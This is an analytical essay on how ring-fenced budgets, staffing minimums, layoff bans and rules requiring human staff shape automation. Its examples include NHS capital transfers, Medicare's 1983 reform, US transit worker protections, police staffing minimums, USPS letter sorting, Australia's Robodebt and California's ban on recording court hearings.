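A ring-fenced budget sets an amount of money rather than a number of workers, so a manager can usually comply with it while replacing workers with machines.

Suppose an English council must spend £1 million a year on helping smokers quit. It employs 20 advisers at £45,000 each and has £100,000 left for supplies. An app costing £150,000 a year would let 15 advisers help the same number of smokers. If the council bought the app and cut five posts, it would save £75,000 a year after paying for the app, and it would have to spend that on helping smokers quit too. It could rehire one adviser with the money, but the spending rule would not require it to.

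Protecting the budget might even make the app more attractive to a manager, who could then spend the savings on the same service instead of returning them.

A ring fence around wages works more like a staffing floor. If £900,000 had to go on advisers' pay, the council could not afford the app, which costs more than its whole supplies budget. But the ring fence would not protect the number of jobs, because the council could spend the £900,000 on 18 advisers at £50,000 each.

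Ring-fencing money for equipment instead encourages automation. If the council could spend £150,000 only on technology, leaving it unspent would not save any adviser's job. The council might then buy an app that replaced only one adviser, even though the same sum would pay for three.

### Protected money can replace other money

Money is fungible, so a grant reserved for one service can free up money for another. Suppose a council spends £500,000 of its own money on drug treatment and then receives a new £200,000 grant for the same purpose. It can move £200,000 of its own money to road repairs. Auditors would find that the whole grant went on drug treatment, but total spending on treatment would still be £500,000.

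In *Do federal grants boost school spending?* (2004), Nora Gordon studied Title I, a US federal grant for schools with many poor children. The grants changed abruptly when new census figures replaced old counts of poor children, so Gordon could see how districts responded to gains and losses they had not sought. State and local funding hardly changed at first, but within three years local governments had offset a large part of the change in the grants by adjusting their own funding. They did this even though federal law requires the grant to add to local money, not replace it.

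A grant can pay for a teacher's job that the district would have funded anyway. To know whether the grant protects the teacher, a researcher has to estimate what the district would have spent without the grant.

### England's health service

A government that has promised to protect a service's whole budget has less room to withdraw other funding from it. England's health service was close to that position in the 2010s, when governments promised to raise its budget faster than inflation while they cut most other departments' budgets.

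The health department had separate budgets for capital spending, on lasting assets such as buildings, scanners and computers, and for day-to-day spending, such as wages and medicines. The promise did not guarantee how money would be split between them. From 2015 it covered only the part of the department that paid for care, which excluded most capital spending.

Hospitals ran up deficits because their costs grew faster than their income. Between 2014-15 and 2018-19, the health department covered part of the gap by moving £4.3 billion from capital to day-to-day spending. Darzi's *Independent Investigation of the National Health Service in England* (2024), a review for the government by a surgeon and former health minister, mentions these transfers. According to Civil Service World's *Darzi review*, Darzi also found that Treasury rules and the need to make up deficits sometimes kept hospitals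 with enough capital from using it where they needed it.

The transfers probably protected some jobs. They averaged £860 million a year, enough to fund about 17,000 posts at an assumed £50,000 each, in a service with more than a million staff. Some of the money must have gone on medicines and other supplies, so the number of jobs protected was probably lower.

According to NHS Providers, which represents hospitals and other health services, Darzi found that England's capital spending fell £37 billion short of what similar countries invested. The £4.3 billion transferred out of capital budgets is only about 12 per cent of that, so most of the shortfall arose because governments set small capital budgets in the first place. A ban on transfers would have left most of the shortfall in place.

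### Did the shortage of capital slow automation?

English hospitals may have been slow to modernise because they were short of capital and could not buy labour-saving machines, however much the machines would have saved. The cause cannot be a legal nurse-to-patient ratio like California's, because England has none for hospital wards.

Tight capital budgets therefore probably did more than staffing rules to delay labour-saving technology in England. This is an inference, because Darzi's £37 billion does not separate machines that replace workers from other investment. Much of it would have gone on buildings. Some hospitals treat mental health patients in Victorian-era cells, and a fifth of the buildings used for primary care, such as GP surgeries, are older than the health service. Repairing these buildings would improve care without replacing many staff.

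Better computers might not have replaced many staff either. In the Californian study of electronic records, nursing hours rose after hospitals installed the software. English hospitals that went without such systems may have lost out on better care more than on wage savings.

In its 2025 Spending Review, the government promised up to £10 billion for health service technology and digital services by 2028-29. It also set day-to-day budgets until 2028-29 and capital budgets until 2029-30. Hospitals should therefore find it easier to pay for labour-saving systems than they did in the 2010s. But they could face the same pressure to spend the money on deficits, and a multi-year promise will not help if ministers allow new transfers.

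A strict ring fence around capital would also not cover some of the technology. Software that a hospital buys outright usually counts as capital, but a yearly subscription usually counts as day-to-day spending. A hospital that subscribes to monitoring software therefore pays for it from the same budget as its nurses. It can then spend less on nurses and more on software without asking to move money between budgets, so workers lose whatever protection the separation gave them.

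### What happened when Medicare paid for equipment but not wages

English hospitals had too little capital and used some of it to cover running costs. Medicare's 1983 payment reform gave American hospitals nearly the opposite incentive. It made labour more expensive relative to capital, so they relied more on equipment.

Acemoglu and Finkelstein could measure the effect because the reform mattered more to some hospitals than to others. Medicare patients accounted for 38 per cent of patient days at the average hospital, but almost none at children's hospitals, which were exempt. They followed about 6,200 hospitals from 1980 to 1986, comparing hospitals that had many Medicare patients with hospitals that had few. The two groups had shown no consistent difference in trend before the reform, which makes it more plausible that the reform caused the later difference.

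The estimates imply that the average hospital's labour spending was almost 8 per cent lower by the third year than it would have been without the reform. This measure of labour spending is rough because it includes supplies and services that hospitals bought from outside. The shift towards capital involved little money because capital costs equalled only about 4.5 per cent of operating costs.

The researchers also looked at ten advanced technologies separately. After they allowed for the chance of false positives across the ten tests, the reform had a clear effect on three: CT scanners, open-heart surgery and intensive care for newborns. Of the hospitals without a CT scanner in 1980, 41 per cent had one by 1986, and the reform seems to account for about 9 of those 41 percentage points.

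A change in Medicare payments led hospitals to open units for newborns, even though newborns are not usually Medicare patients. One explanation the researchers offer is that hospitals had a lot of freedom in deciding which costs to assign to Medicare. If so, this is another example of fungibility, because a scheme mainly for older people helped to pay for newborns' equipment.

The American result suggests that the way a funder divides money between wages and equipment can change staffing within three years, even without a rule about jobs. By the same logic, England's tight capital budgets should have led its hospitals to employ more people and use fewer machines than they otherwise would have. But the comparison is loose, because a CT scanner does not do a nurse's job and the American savings on labour seem to have come partly from shorter hospital stays.

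### Transit grants that protect employees

A funder can also write protection for workers into a grant. The United States has done this for public transport since 1964, when Congress began paying for buses and trains as private operators failed. According to the Reason Foundation's *An outdated federal law prevents transit automation*, union support was critical to passing the law, and Congress included the worker protections in section 13(c) to win that support.

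Section 13(c) is a no-displacement rule attached to federal transit grants. Before a transit agency can receive a grant, the Department of Labor must certify that the agency has fair arrangements to protect employees whom the grant might affect. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mass Transit Employee Protections, (Section 13(c)) of the Federal Transit Act* lists what these arrangements must include, such as keeping existing benefits, paid training and priority in rehiring for anyone who loses a job. Workers harmed by a federally funded project can claim compensation.

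Critics have long argued that this discourages new technology. GAO's *Transit Labor Arrangements* (2001), a survey by Congress's audit office, put the question to the 105 largest transit agencies. Ninety-two replied, and 85 per cent of them said section 13(c) did not affect their decisions about whether to adopt new technology. The answers about particular technologies were similar:

| Technology | Agencies that considered it | Agencies whose decision section 13(c) influenced |
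|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted dispatching and scheduling | 76 | 2 |
| Satellite tracking of vehicles | 71 | 2 |
| On-board security monitoring | 65 | 4 |
| Articulated buses | 30 | 1 |

Articulated buses are the clearest labour-saving item in the table, because one driver can carry more passengers. In the previous five years, 87 per cent of the agencies had received no claims for compensation, and the eight that had resolved any paid an average of about $188,000 each.

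The rule had more effect on outsourcing. Forty-six per cent of agencies said the rule made it harder to contract out regular bus and train routes. In 1980, a union in Eugene, Oregon, objected to a plan to have an outside firm refurbish buses. The Department of Labor withheld its certificate, and the transit agency later estimated that it lost $500,000 in savings.

The survey is limited evidence for two reasons. Transit was growing at the time, and 84 per cent of the agencies had more employees than five years earlier. An expanding agency can adopt a labour-saving machine and give its workers something else to do, so the rule places little burden on it. The survey also covered only technologies that each save a modest amount of work, not driverless trains, which would remove whole jobs.

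IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to rewrite section 13(c), focuses on driverless trains. More than 60 metro lines worldwide run with no staff on board, but no older American metro has converted to driverless operation. IFP blames the certification process. The law does not define "fair and equitable", the Department of Labor seldom explains its decisions, and there is no firm deadline. Agencies lose their grants when certification is delayed, while unions lose nothing, so agencies avoid proposing anything a union might contest.

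Section 13(c) could plausibly stop projects before anyone proposes them, and a count of claims or refusals would miss those projects. But IFP has not shown that it is the main obstacle. Converting an old line costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and New York's subway has a union contract that would protect its crews anyway. In the 2001 survey, 85 per cent of agencies said they would have to bargain with unions even without section 13(c).

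IFP's own example from Miami shows that section 13(c) can allow driverless trains while reducing the savings from them. In 1986 the city replaced some downtown bus routes with an automated line called the Metromover. The section 13(c) agreement guaranteed the displaced bus drivers jobs on it as technicians or station monitors, and nobody lost their job. A county review in 2001 found that the line was overstaffed for its size, which helped make each ride unusually expensive.

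Paris's terms for converting Line 1 would probably also satisfy most of section 13(c), since the 200 drivers who moved to other lines kept their pay and the other 42 trained as supervisors. If American agencies knew in advance that a similar offer would win approval, much of IFP's objection would disappear, and current workers would keep their protection.

### San Francisco's minimum of 1,971 police officers

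Voters can require a city to employ a minimum number of police officers, but the city may struggle to pay for or recruit them. In 1994 San Francisco's voters required the city to have at least 1,971 police officers on full duty. The number came from the 1979 settlement of a discrimination lawsuit and may simply have been the number of posts in that year's budget, according to *Deep dive on the SFPD mandatory staffing minimum* (2020), a blog that campaigned for repeal.

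The force grew from 1,820 officers in April 1994 to 2,021 in March 1998. About 45 of those were on leave or restricted duties, which left 1,976 on full duty, five more than the minimum. The figures come from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' 1998 audit, *Section 3. Minimum Sworn Staffing and Civilianization*.

Many of the extra officers went into offices, although the measure required new officers to work on patrol, community policing or investigations. The number of officers in administration and support rose by 30 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in district patrol. Some of the office staff were injured officers whom the force had moved there. Even after setting aside posts for such officers, the auditors found 157 posts that cheaper civilian staff could fill.

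The minimum made it expensive to use civilians. Replacing the 157 officers with civilians would normally have saved the city $2.24 million a year. Because the city could not go below 1,971 officers, it would have had to keep the officers and hire the civilians as well, at a cost of $8.7 million. This would have freed the 157 officers for police work, but the city did not have the money.

The audit did not study office software, but the minimum would presumably have removed the saving from that too, since the city could only have moved the officers replaced by the software to street duty.

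The minimum was not the only reason officers did clerical work. The number of civilian employees fell by 23 per cent between 1990 and 1993, before the vote, because the city protected officers when it cut budgets. After the vote the number stayed almost level, at 369 in April 1994 and 372 in October 1997. The minimum seems to have made the earlier cuts harder to reverse.

To address this, San Francisco later let the minimum fall by one for each officer's post it gave to a civilian, provided that the police chief and the city's controller certified that patrols and emergency cover would not suffer. The city could convert a post only when it became vacant, so no officer would be laid off. The rule resembles the lower staffing minimum for Japanese care homes that install monitors, except that it rewarded the city for using cheaper workers rather than machines. The campaign blog infers from the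 charter's wording that the city never completed the review needed to identify the posts.

### How often do cities miss their police targets?

After the 1990s, San Francisco often fell short of its police staffing minimum. Pendergast wrote in an undated article that the force was about 50 officers below the minimum and had complied only sporadically. In 2020 the police union claimed that the department had never met the minimum in recent history, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. The repeal campaigners thought the city was probably above it. The two sides could disagree because nobody had settled which officers counted toward the minimum. A consultant's estimate of 1,911 officers, for example, left out those at the airport and included some who were not on full duty.

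The charter's staffing section required officials to do everything necessary to comply but set no fine for failure. San Francisco could therefore miss its target for years without a direct financial penalty, unlike a California hospital that breaks its nurse ratio today.

Voters repealed the minimum in November 2020 and replaced it with a staffing report every two years, according to the police department's latest report (SFPD, 2025). By May 2025 the city was about 500 officers short of a recommended 2,074, according to Axios' *Mayor Lurie launches sweeping police staffing overhaul* (2025). The force was therefore roughly 400 officers below the old legal minimum.

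Matt Dorsey, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, argued in *Charter Amendment Request* (2023) that repealing the city's police staffing minimum had done more to speed up the loss of officers than to slow it. The timing fits his claim, but the same document describes a nationwide police shortage, which could have caused the loss by itself. A fair test would compare San Francisco with similar cities that had no minimum to repeal.

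Dallas has combined a staffing minimum with protected funding. In November 2024 its voters passed Proposition U, which requires the city to have at least 4,000 full-time police officers. It also requires the city to spend at least half of each year's increase in revenue on police and fire pensions, higher starting pay for police, and reaching the 4,000-officer minimum.

The city and the state disagree about what counts as revenue. Dallas calculated an increase of $61 million for the 2026 financial year, half of which is about $30 million. The Bond Buyer reported that the Texas attorney general has sued, arguing that revenue would grow by about $220 million and that the city left out large parts of it without a legal reason. Half of that would be about $110 million. A protected budget set as a share of revenue can therefore be almost four times as large under one definition of revenue as under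 another.

Cuts to other services have paid for part of this protection, and a count of police jobs alone would leave them out. Dallas's 2026 budget funded 350 new officers while cutting libraries, swimming pools and some city jobs (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The proposed budget for the next year raised police and fire funding by $83 million but grew by only $80 million overall (Cardona, 2026, *Dallas police, fire funds to increase by $83M*). That would leave about $3 million less for everything else, before inflation.

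Dallas still had only 3,427 police officers in November 2026, 573 short of the 4,000 it needs, according to WBAP's *Dallas Police Force Falls To 3,427 Ahead Of Public Safety Review* (2026). Money is only part of the problem. In 2025 the council dropped its requirement that recruits have some college education, and it held that year's hiring target to 300 because of limits on staffing and training. Police1 reported that city officials expected to have about 4,060 officers by the end of the 2029 financial year. That is still possible. If Dallas hires 400 officers a year and loses 190, it will have about 4,057 after three years.

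Until then, the minimum gives Dallas little reason to avoid labour-saving technology. A city that cannot find enough officers benefits from software that shortens their paperwork, because they can spend the time on police work that would otherwise go undone. The incentive could change once the force passes 4,000. If Dallas then had more officers than it wanted, software that replaced some of them would no longer save wages, and the city might start giving officers the clerical jobs that San Francisco gave them in the 1990s.

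## How did post offices and benefit agencies automate in the past?

The US Postal Service promised in 1978 never to lay off its long-serving staff, but the contract let machines do their tasks, and machines took over most letter sorting. An Australian benefits agency had no staffing floor to protect the jobs of staff who checked suspected debts, and no effective safeguard to ensure that a person checked each debt. It removed staff from this work in little more than a year, and the government later had to repay hundreds of thousands of people.

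### What the postal layoff ban covered

Before 1978, the postal unions' contract barred the Postal Service from laying off any regular employee during its term. The Postal Service wanted to change this, and the dispute went to an arbitrator, James Healy. According to Das (2017), a later arbitration ruling on the same clause, Healy gave permanent protection from layoff to everyone in the regular workforce on 15 September 1978. The Postal Service could lay off people hired later until they had completed six years of service, when they gained the same protection. The award therefore favoured existing staff over new recruits, much as the 1963 railway award favoured senior firemen.

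The contract did little to restrict automation. APWU's *Agreement between United States Postal Service and American Postal Workers Union, AFL-CIO* (1978) required managers to give the unions at least 90 days' notice of major new equipment, offer any new jobs to current employees who could learn them, and protect the pay of people they could not place in an equal job. But the Postal Service kept the right to introduce the equipment. Large post offices had to have 90 per cent full-time employees, but this rule set no minimum number of staff.

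### From hand sorting to optical reading

GAO's *Automation Is Restraining But Not Reducing Costs* (1992) compares the three ways of sorting letters that the Postal Service was then using side by side:

| Method | Letters sorted per hour | Cost per 1,000 letters | Who reads the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | About 600 per clerk | $42 | A clerk |
| Letter-sorting machine, from the late 1960s | About 2,800 per clerk | $19 | A clerk |
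| Optical reader and barcode sorter, from 1982 | More than 30,000 per machine | $3 | The machine |

With the letter-sorting machine, clerks no longer had to put each letter in the right pigeonhole. Up to 12 clerks sat at keyboards, reading addresses and keying in codes, and the machine carried each letter to a bin. One worker told USPS Link (2021), the Postal Service's staff newsletter, that clerks trained to key one letter a second, although errors and breakdowns kept them below that rate.

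With 12 clerks, one of these machines could sort about 33,600 letters an hour, roughly as many as an optical reader. The optical reader saved money because it didn't need the 12 clerks. It read the address, looked it up in a directory and sprayed a barcode on the envelope, and other machines then sorted the letter by its barcode. Workers still had to load the machines and empty the bins.

Barcodes also made some of the clerks' knowledge unnecessary. The five-digit ZIP code of 1963 directed a letter only to a post office, where a clerk who had memorised the streets on each delivery route had to sort it again. Four more digits, added in 1983, identified part of a route, such as one side of a street. Two more, added in 1993, identified the street number, so machines could put letters in the carrier's delivery order. Carriers were spending about four hours a day in the office preparing their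 mail, and the Postal Service hoped to halve that.

The first optical readers could read only the last line of an address and depended on customers to write the nine-digit code, which few did. Machines that could read the whole address arrived in 1988, but they could not read handwriting and still rejected about half the letters they received.

The Postal Service used remote barcoding to sort letters that its machines could not read. A machine photographed each of these letters and sprayed an identifying tag on the back. A clerk in another building, working only from the picture on a screen, typed in enough of the address to find the right code. The code went back to the sorting plant, where a machine recognised the tag and printed the barcode.

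Managers expected the remote jobs that automation created to be temporary, but computers improved only slowly at reading mail. In 1996 they could recognise about 35 per cent of machine-printed letters and 2 per cent of handwritten ones, according to Mailing Systems Technology's *The Postal Service Revolution*. Automation later eliminated most of the remote jobs. The Postal Service once had as many as 55 remote centres and now has one, in Salt Lake City, according to The Verge Today's *Usps 250th anniversary pioneer modern technology*.

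### Why the savings came late

In the early 1990s, the Postal Service expected automation to save 84,000 to 100,000 work-years (a work-year is one employee's work for a year) by 1995. About half of the saving would come from avoiding future hiring, and more than 40,000 would be an actual cut in work-years.

Instead, the amount of work increased. GAO's *Automation Is Taking Longer and Producing Less Than Expected* (1995) found that even the time spent sorting letters by hand rose by 5.3 per cent in 1993 and 2.9 per cent in 1994. The Postal Service put the budget savings from automation in 1994 at $41 million, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its operating costs. Postal officials blamed growth in mail volume, but their plan had allowed for 1.7 per cent a year and the actual rate was 1.9 per cent.

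The main technical problem was a shortage of barcodes. The Postal Service and its customers barcoded 60 billion letters in 1993 instead of the planned 80 billion. Postage discounts made this worse by rewarding businesses more for sorting their mail in advance than for printing barcodes on it. Post offices also lacked room for about a fifth of the machine capacity they needed to sort letters into delivery order.

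Management also contributed to the delays. A reorganisation in 1992 abolished the central office that oversaw automation, and the Postal Service had to set up a new one the next year. Many carriers did not trust the machines and re-sorted letters that were already in order. In 1994, carriers were still doing this on about a third of the routes that received machine-ordered letters. The Postal Service lowered its estimate of the time each carrier would save from two hours a day to 80 minutes.

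Rising pay also more than offset the savings from automation. In 1991, work in the areas most affected by automation fell by about 3,600 work-years, worth $138 million, but higher pay and benefits added $627 million to the cost of the remaining work.

### Did machines or the decline in mail cut the jobs?

The next table combines figures from USPS's *Number of Postal Employees Since 1926* (2026) and USPS's *Pieces of Mail Handled, Number of Post Offices, Income, and Expenses* (2026) with a productivity index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing* (2025):

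| Year | Items of mail (billions) | Employees | Output per hour (2017 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 84.9 | 549,000 | Not available |
| 1980 | 106.3 | 536,000 | Not available |
| 1990 | 166.3 | 761,000 | 99.7 |
| 2000 | 207.9 | 788,000 | 111.0 |
| 2010 | 170.9 | 584,000 | 111.4 |
| 2020 | 129.2 | 496,000 | 96.4 |
| 2025 | 108.7 | 531,000 | 77.9 (2024) |

The employment figures cover "regular" staff in 1970, full-time staff in 1980 and career staff from 1990, so part of the apparent jump in the 1980s comes from the change in definition. Career staff are permanent employees, so that count leaves out temporary workers.

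GAO cites a study by the Postal Rate Commission, which then regulated postage, for the years before the productivity index begins. Postal productivity grew much faster than private business productivity during the 1970s, when letter-sorting machines spread. The commission credited the machines, larger sorting plants and hiring freezes, which were needed to turn the time saved into lower staffing. Postal productivity did not improve from 1982 to 1989, the first years of optical reading.

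Career employment at the Postal Service peaked in 1999, seven years before mail volume did. Between 1999 and 2006, mail volume grew by 6 per cent, but the Postal Service shed about 102,000 career jobs, or 13 per cent. Automation probably explains much of the job losses, since clerks accounted for nearly all of the jobs lost between 1998 and 2002, according to its staffing figures. Some of the work also moved to businesses that sorted their own mail in return for a discount.

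Another 205,000 career jobs disappeared between 2006 and 2013, while mail volume fell by 26 per cent. Cutting jobs by the same percentage would have removed about 179,000. The decline in mail probably accounts for fewer losses than that, because a carrier with less mail still has to walk the same route. At least a third of the career jobs lost between 1999 and 2013 therefore went for reasons other than falling volume, although machines were not the only other reason.

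The relationship has not held since 2013. Mail has fallen by a further 31 per cent, while career employment has risen by 8 per cent. Part of the rise came from replacing temporary staff with permanent ones. The Postal Service had about 35,000 more career employees in 2025 than in 2020 but 55,000 fewer other employees, according to the Postal Regulatory Commission's *Financial Analysis of United States Postal Service Financial Results and 10-K Statement* (2026). Its broadest measure of productivity fell in nine of the last ten years. A network that has to reach every address becomes less productive as mail declines, however good its sorting machines are.

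### Did the layoff ban delay the machines?

The layoff ban seems to have affected how the Postal Service cut jobs much more than when it brought in machines. A witness for the Postal Service told Das that it had never laid anyone off under the 1978 clause, even though it could have laid off newer staff. Instead, it moved people to other jobs at the same grade and pay, offered early retirement and left vacancies unfilled. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Postal Service Workforce Size* (2014) attributes the later cuts mainly to attrition and payments to staff who left.

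Attrition was also fast enough for the Postal Service's plans. Career employment fell by almost 39,000 between May 1989 and the autumn of 1991 because the service hired fewer people, and the plan for 1992 to 1995 required a cut of about the same size over four years. That plan failed because the machines did not remove enough work, so a right to lay off senior staff would not have made it succeed.

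The union told Das that transfers could send employees so far away that they had to move house, and that the Postal Service was using the threat of reassignment to push people into retirement.

Some evidence suggests that the ban delayed the savings. Sorting plants saved about 2,400 work-years in 1991, but work such as preparing mail and moving it around the building grew by 2,100. GAO suggested that managers had temporarily moved displaced sorters into these tasks. The Postal Service blamed much of the increase on parcels, the Gulf War and other causes. Postal inspectors also found managers sending letters to slower machines, or to clerks who sorted by hand, partly to keep those workers busy. But using slower methods than necessary accounted for only 15 per cent of the $187 million in waste the inspectors identified.

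The ban also gave managers a reason to hire temporary staff. From 1992 they filled some posts with "transitional" employees, whom they could dismiss once machines took over the work. By August 1993 there were more than 41,000 of them. The Postal Service then agreed with the union to limit their number, and career employment rose sharply. GAO's *Postal Employment and Barcoding* (1995) reports that total employment grew by 9.5 per cent between April 1993 and November 1995.

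A different part of the contract did slow automation. The Postal Service had planned to hire contractors to type in the addresses for remote barcoding, and the unions objected. In May 1993 an arbitrator ruled that the Postal Service must first offer the work to its own employees. The dispute delayed the system, which had only 25 of its planned 83 sites in 1993 and barcoded 3 billion letters instead of 13 billion. The two sides settled in November, and installation resumed early in 1994. The unions had won a claim to the work, which the layoff ban did not give them, but that claim only determined who would type in the addresses until computers could read them.

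These judgements lack a proper comparison. The layoff ban covered the whole country, so nobody can compare American post offices with and without it.

### Australia's automated welfare debts

Australia's debt scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people on benefits had reported with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. Before the scheme, compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious-looking cases a year and could ask an employer for payroll records.

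The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget and opened an online system nationwide in September 2016. The system sent letters to people whose figures did not match and told them to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. At its peak it sent about 20,000 letters a week. If someone did not reply or had no payslips, the system could calculate a debt by spreading the person's annual earnings evenly over the year.

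Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so this averaging could create a debt where there was none. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for the first half of the year and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming:

| Per fortnight | First half of year | Second half of year |
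|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $0 | $2,000 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | $50 | No claim |

She followed the rules and owes nothing. Averaging makes it look as if she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so the system sends her a bill for $5,850. The method works for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits move in and out of work.

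In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful, with the government's agreement, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2021 the court approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government cancelled the debts, repaid the money and added A$112 million under the settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

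### What the royal commission said about human review

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in its July 2023 report that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. Officers could previously notice that a person's work was irregular and look for better evidence. The new system left that job to the recipients, some of whom were ill, had moved house or no longer had their payslips. The commission recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to get them reviewed, and allowing independent experts to examine the rules behind those decisions.

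Human involvement would not have been enough by itself. Staff had sometimes used averaging before the scheme, and they also used it in the scheme's first year, before the online system opened. The department had legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on the method. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers in 2017 that the system was producing false debts, and appeals tribunal members overturned debts based on averaging, but the department carried on. Those people could object or correct single cases, but none had the power to stop the calculation.

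The commission estimated that running the scheme and winding it up cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

### Protecting employees or protecting a function

A postal-style layoff ban would probably not have prevented Robodebt. The department could have kept every compliance officer on full pay, moved them to its phone lines and still issued the debts by computer. A minimum number of compliance officers might have been little more effective, unless a rule also set out their duties.

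A rule that protected the function would have required an officer to obtain evidence of fortnightly earnings before the department claimed any money. When the caseload rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, checking each case as before would have required about 50 times as much of officers' time, or a much quicker way to get payroll records. The rule would have drastically slowed the scheme, including the recovery of debts that people really owed.

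The lack of such a rule helps explain how Australia could change its system nationwide in 16 months, while American post offices were still struggling with barcodes 13 years after their first optical readers. Technology also explains part of the gap, because the Postal Service had to buy and house thousands of machines, while the Australian department mainly had to change its software and letters.

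The two systems also treated missing information differently. When a postal machine could not read an address, it passed the letter to a person, and a mistake usually meant a late or misdirected letter. The postal service could therefore automate more of the reading as its computers improved, and clerks handled the rest. When the Australian system had no payslips, it used an average instead and billed the recipient. It issued debts in many of the difficult cases, which were the ones that most needed an officer.

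## What does a rule achieve that requires a person to be present?

Australia had no effective rule requiring an officer to check each Robodebt bill. In California, by contrast, state law barred civil courts from making an official audio recording of most hearings, because a human reporter was supposed to take down every word. The courts often had no reporter available, so millions of hearings left no record.

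### Courtrooms with neither a reporter nor a recording

Court reporters take down what everyone says, using a shorthand machine or voice-writing equipment, and later produce a transcript. Someone who loses a case can rarely appeal successfully without a transcript, because appeal judges presume that the trial judge was right unless the record shows a mistake. *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct* (Guerrero, 2026), the California Supreme Court's opinion on the ban, points out that courts have been able to make audio recordings easily for decades. Federal courts and many other states use such recordings.

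Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic court reporting* (2026) describes the Californian rules that applied until August 2026:

| Type of case | Did the court have to supply a reporter? | Could it record the hearing if no reporter was available? |
|---|---|---|
| Felony and juvenile | Yes | No |
| Misdemeanour, minor offence and small civil | No | Yes |
| Larger civil, family and probate | Only for people too poor to pay, since 2018 | No |

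California law banned electronic recording in larger civil, family and probate cases but did not generally require courts to provide a reporter. A court that cut its civil reporters could therefore carry on without a record. According to SEIU, a union that represents many reporters, courts laid off their civil and family reporters between 2009 and 2012 because of budget cuts, and most did not refill the posts. The state's nurse ratios, by contrast, made it illegal for hospitals to cut required nurses, and they seem to have kept hospital staffing steady through the same recession.

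California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California* counts 4.21 million hearings of these types between April 2023 and March 2026, of which about 3.01 million, or 71 per cent, had no verbatim record. A private reporter for a trial costs about $3,300 a day. People who couldn't afford one could ask for a postponement, which might last months, or go ahead without one and lose most of their chance of an appeal. Some were seeking protection from a violent partner or custody of a child.

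The courts employ 1,101 reporters and say they need 458 more, who would cost about $94 million a year at the median of about $205,000 each in pay and benefits. Between January 2023 and March 2026 the courts hired about 382 reporters and lost 366. At that rate they would need about 96 years to fill the gap, although they did somewhat better in 2025 after offering bonuses and higher pay.

The reporters' unions blame the courts for the shortage, saying that some have turned away qualified applicants and others offer too little to attract freelancers. About 5,400 people held a reporter's licence in 2024, when the courts had roughly 300 vacancies, so there were enough reporters in principle. But many can earn more, or work more flexibly, in private practice. The Los Angeles court offered a signing bonus of up to $50,000 and still had 92 vacancies when CalMatters reported on the dispute in August.

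The ban probably preserved some jobs, since most courtrooms in the four counties in the Supreme Court case already had recording equipment they could have used instead. Nobody appears to have estimated how many. The ban also gave the remaining reporters more bargaining power, because courts couldn't use the obvious substitute. Much of the harm fell on people who went without a record.

### Recording becomes the fallback

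Three of the four county courts allowed recording in some civil cases in 2024 despite the ban. On 10 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a court must provide an official record to anyone who asks for one and cannot afford a private reporter, and must use a recording if no reporter is available. The ban still applies if a reporter is available.

The unions had argued that microphones miss speakers and that parts of recordings are unintelligible. Guerrero answered that a recording "is better than no record at all". That is clearly true when a hearing would otherwise have no record, but it doesn't show that recordings are good enough to replace reporters everywhere.

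Courts have begun to apply the ruling. Four days after the ruling, Santa Clara County Superior Court withdrew the county's narrower policy (*Order Rescinding the General Order re Operation of Electronic Recording Equipment*, 2026). In November, Dangelantonio reported that people in certain cases in Los Angeles could now request an official audio record (*LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings*, 2026). They may still have to pay for a transcript of it, since the ruling did not decide who is entitled to a free one (At the Lectern, *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording*, 2026).

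The ruling could weaken the protection for jobs in a way the Supreme Court did not intend. A court that leaves a reporter's post vacant can now record many of the hearings the reporter would have covered, so it has less reason to fill the post. But the unions' lawyer expects the decision to create jobs, because courts must still use reporters when they can. The outcome will depend on how hard judges make courts look for a reporter before accepting that none is available, which the Supreme Court declined to define precisely.

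A union-sponsored bill, AB 882, was meant to address this problem. It would have allowed recording for people who could not afford a reporter, but only until 2028, and courts that used recording would have had to offer jobs to all qualified reporters unless they had a reasonable basis for refusing. The state Assembly passed it 62 to 4 in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB882*. The courts objected to its hiring rules, and its author withdrew it from a Senate hearing in June 2026. The unions had already defeated a broader recording bill in 2023.

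The legislature has been more willing to let reporters work from another room. In September 2026 it extended trials of remote reporting until July 2028, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2783* (2026). The trials still use a human reporter but don't require one in the courtroom, so one reporter could cover hearings in several buildings without travelling between them. Only five of the 13 counties allowed to run these trials were doing so by June.

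### How class-size limits put pupils in computer rooms

In Florida, a staffing minimum encouraged schools to use technology in place of classroom teachers. Voters approved class-size limits in 2002, and schools had to comply fully by the 2010–11 school year. In core subjects such as mathematics and English, a class could have at most 18 pupils up to third grade, 22 in grades four to eight, and 25 in high school. Online courses had no limit, even when pupils took them in a room at school.

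Suppose a high school taught English to 168 pupils in six classes of 28. Under the limit, it would need a seventh class and another teacher. If 18 of the pupils took English online, the other 150 would fit into six classes of 25. The school would comply without another teacher, and it could put the 18 in a computer room with pupils taking other subjects. Without the limit, it would not have needed to move anyone online.

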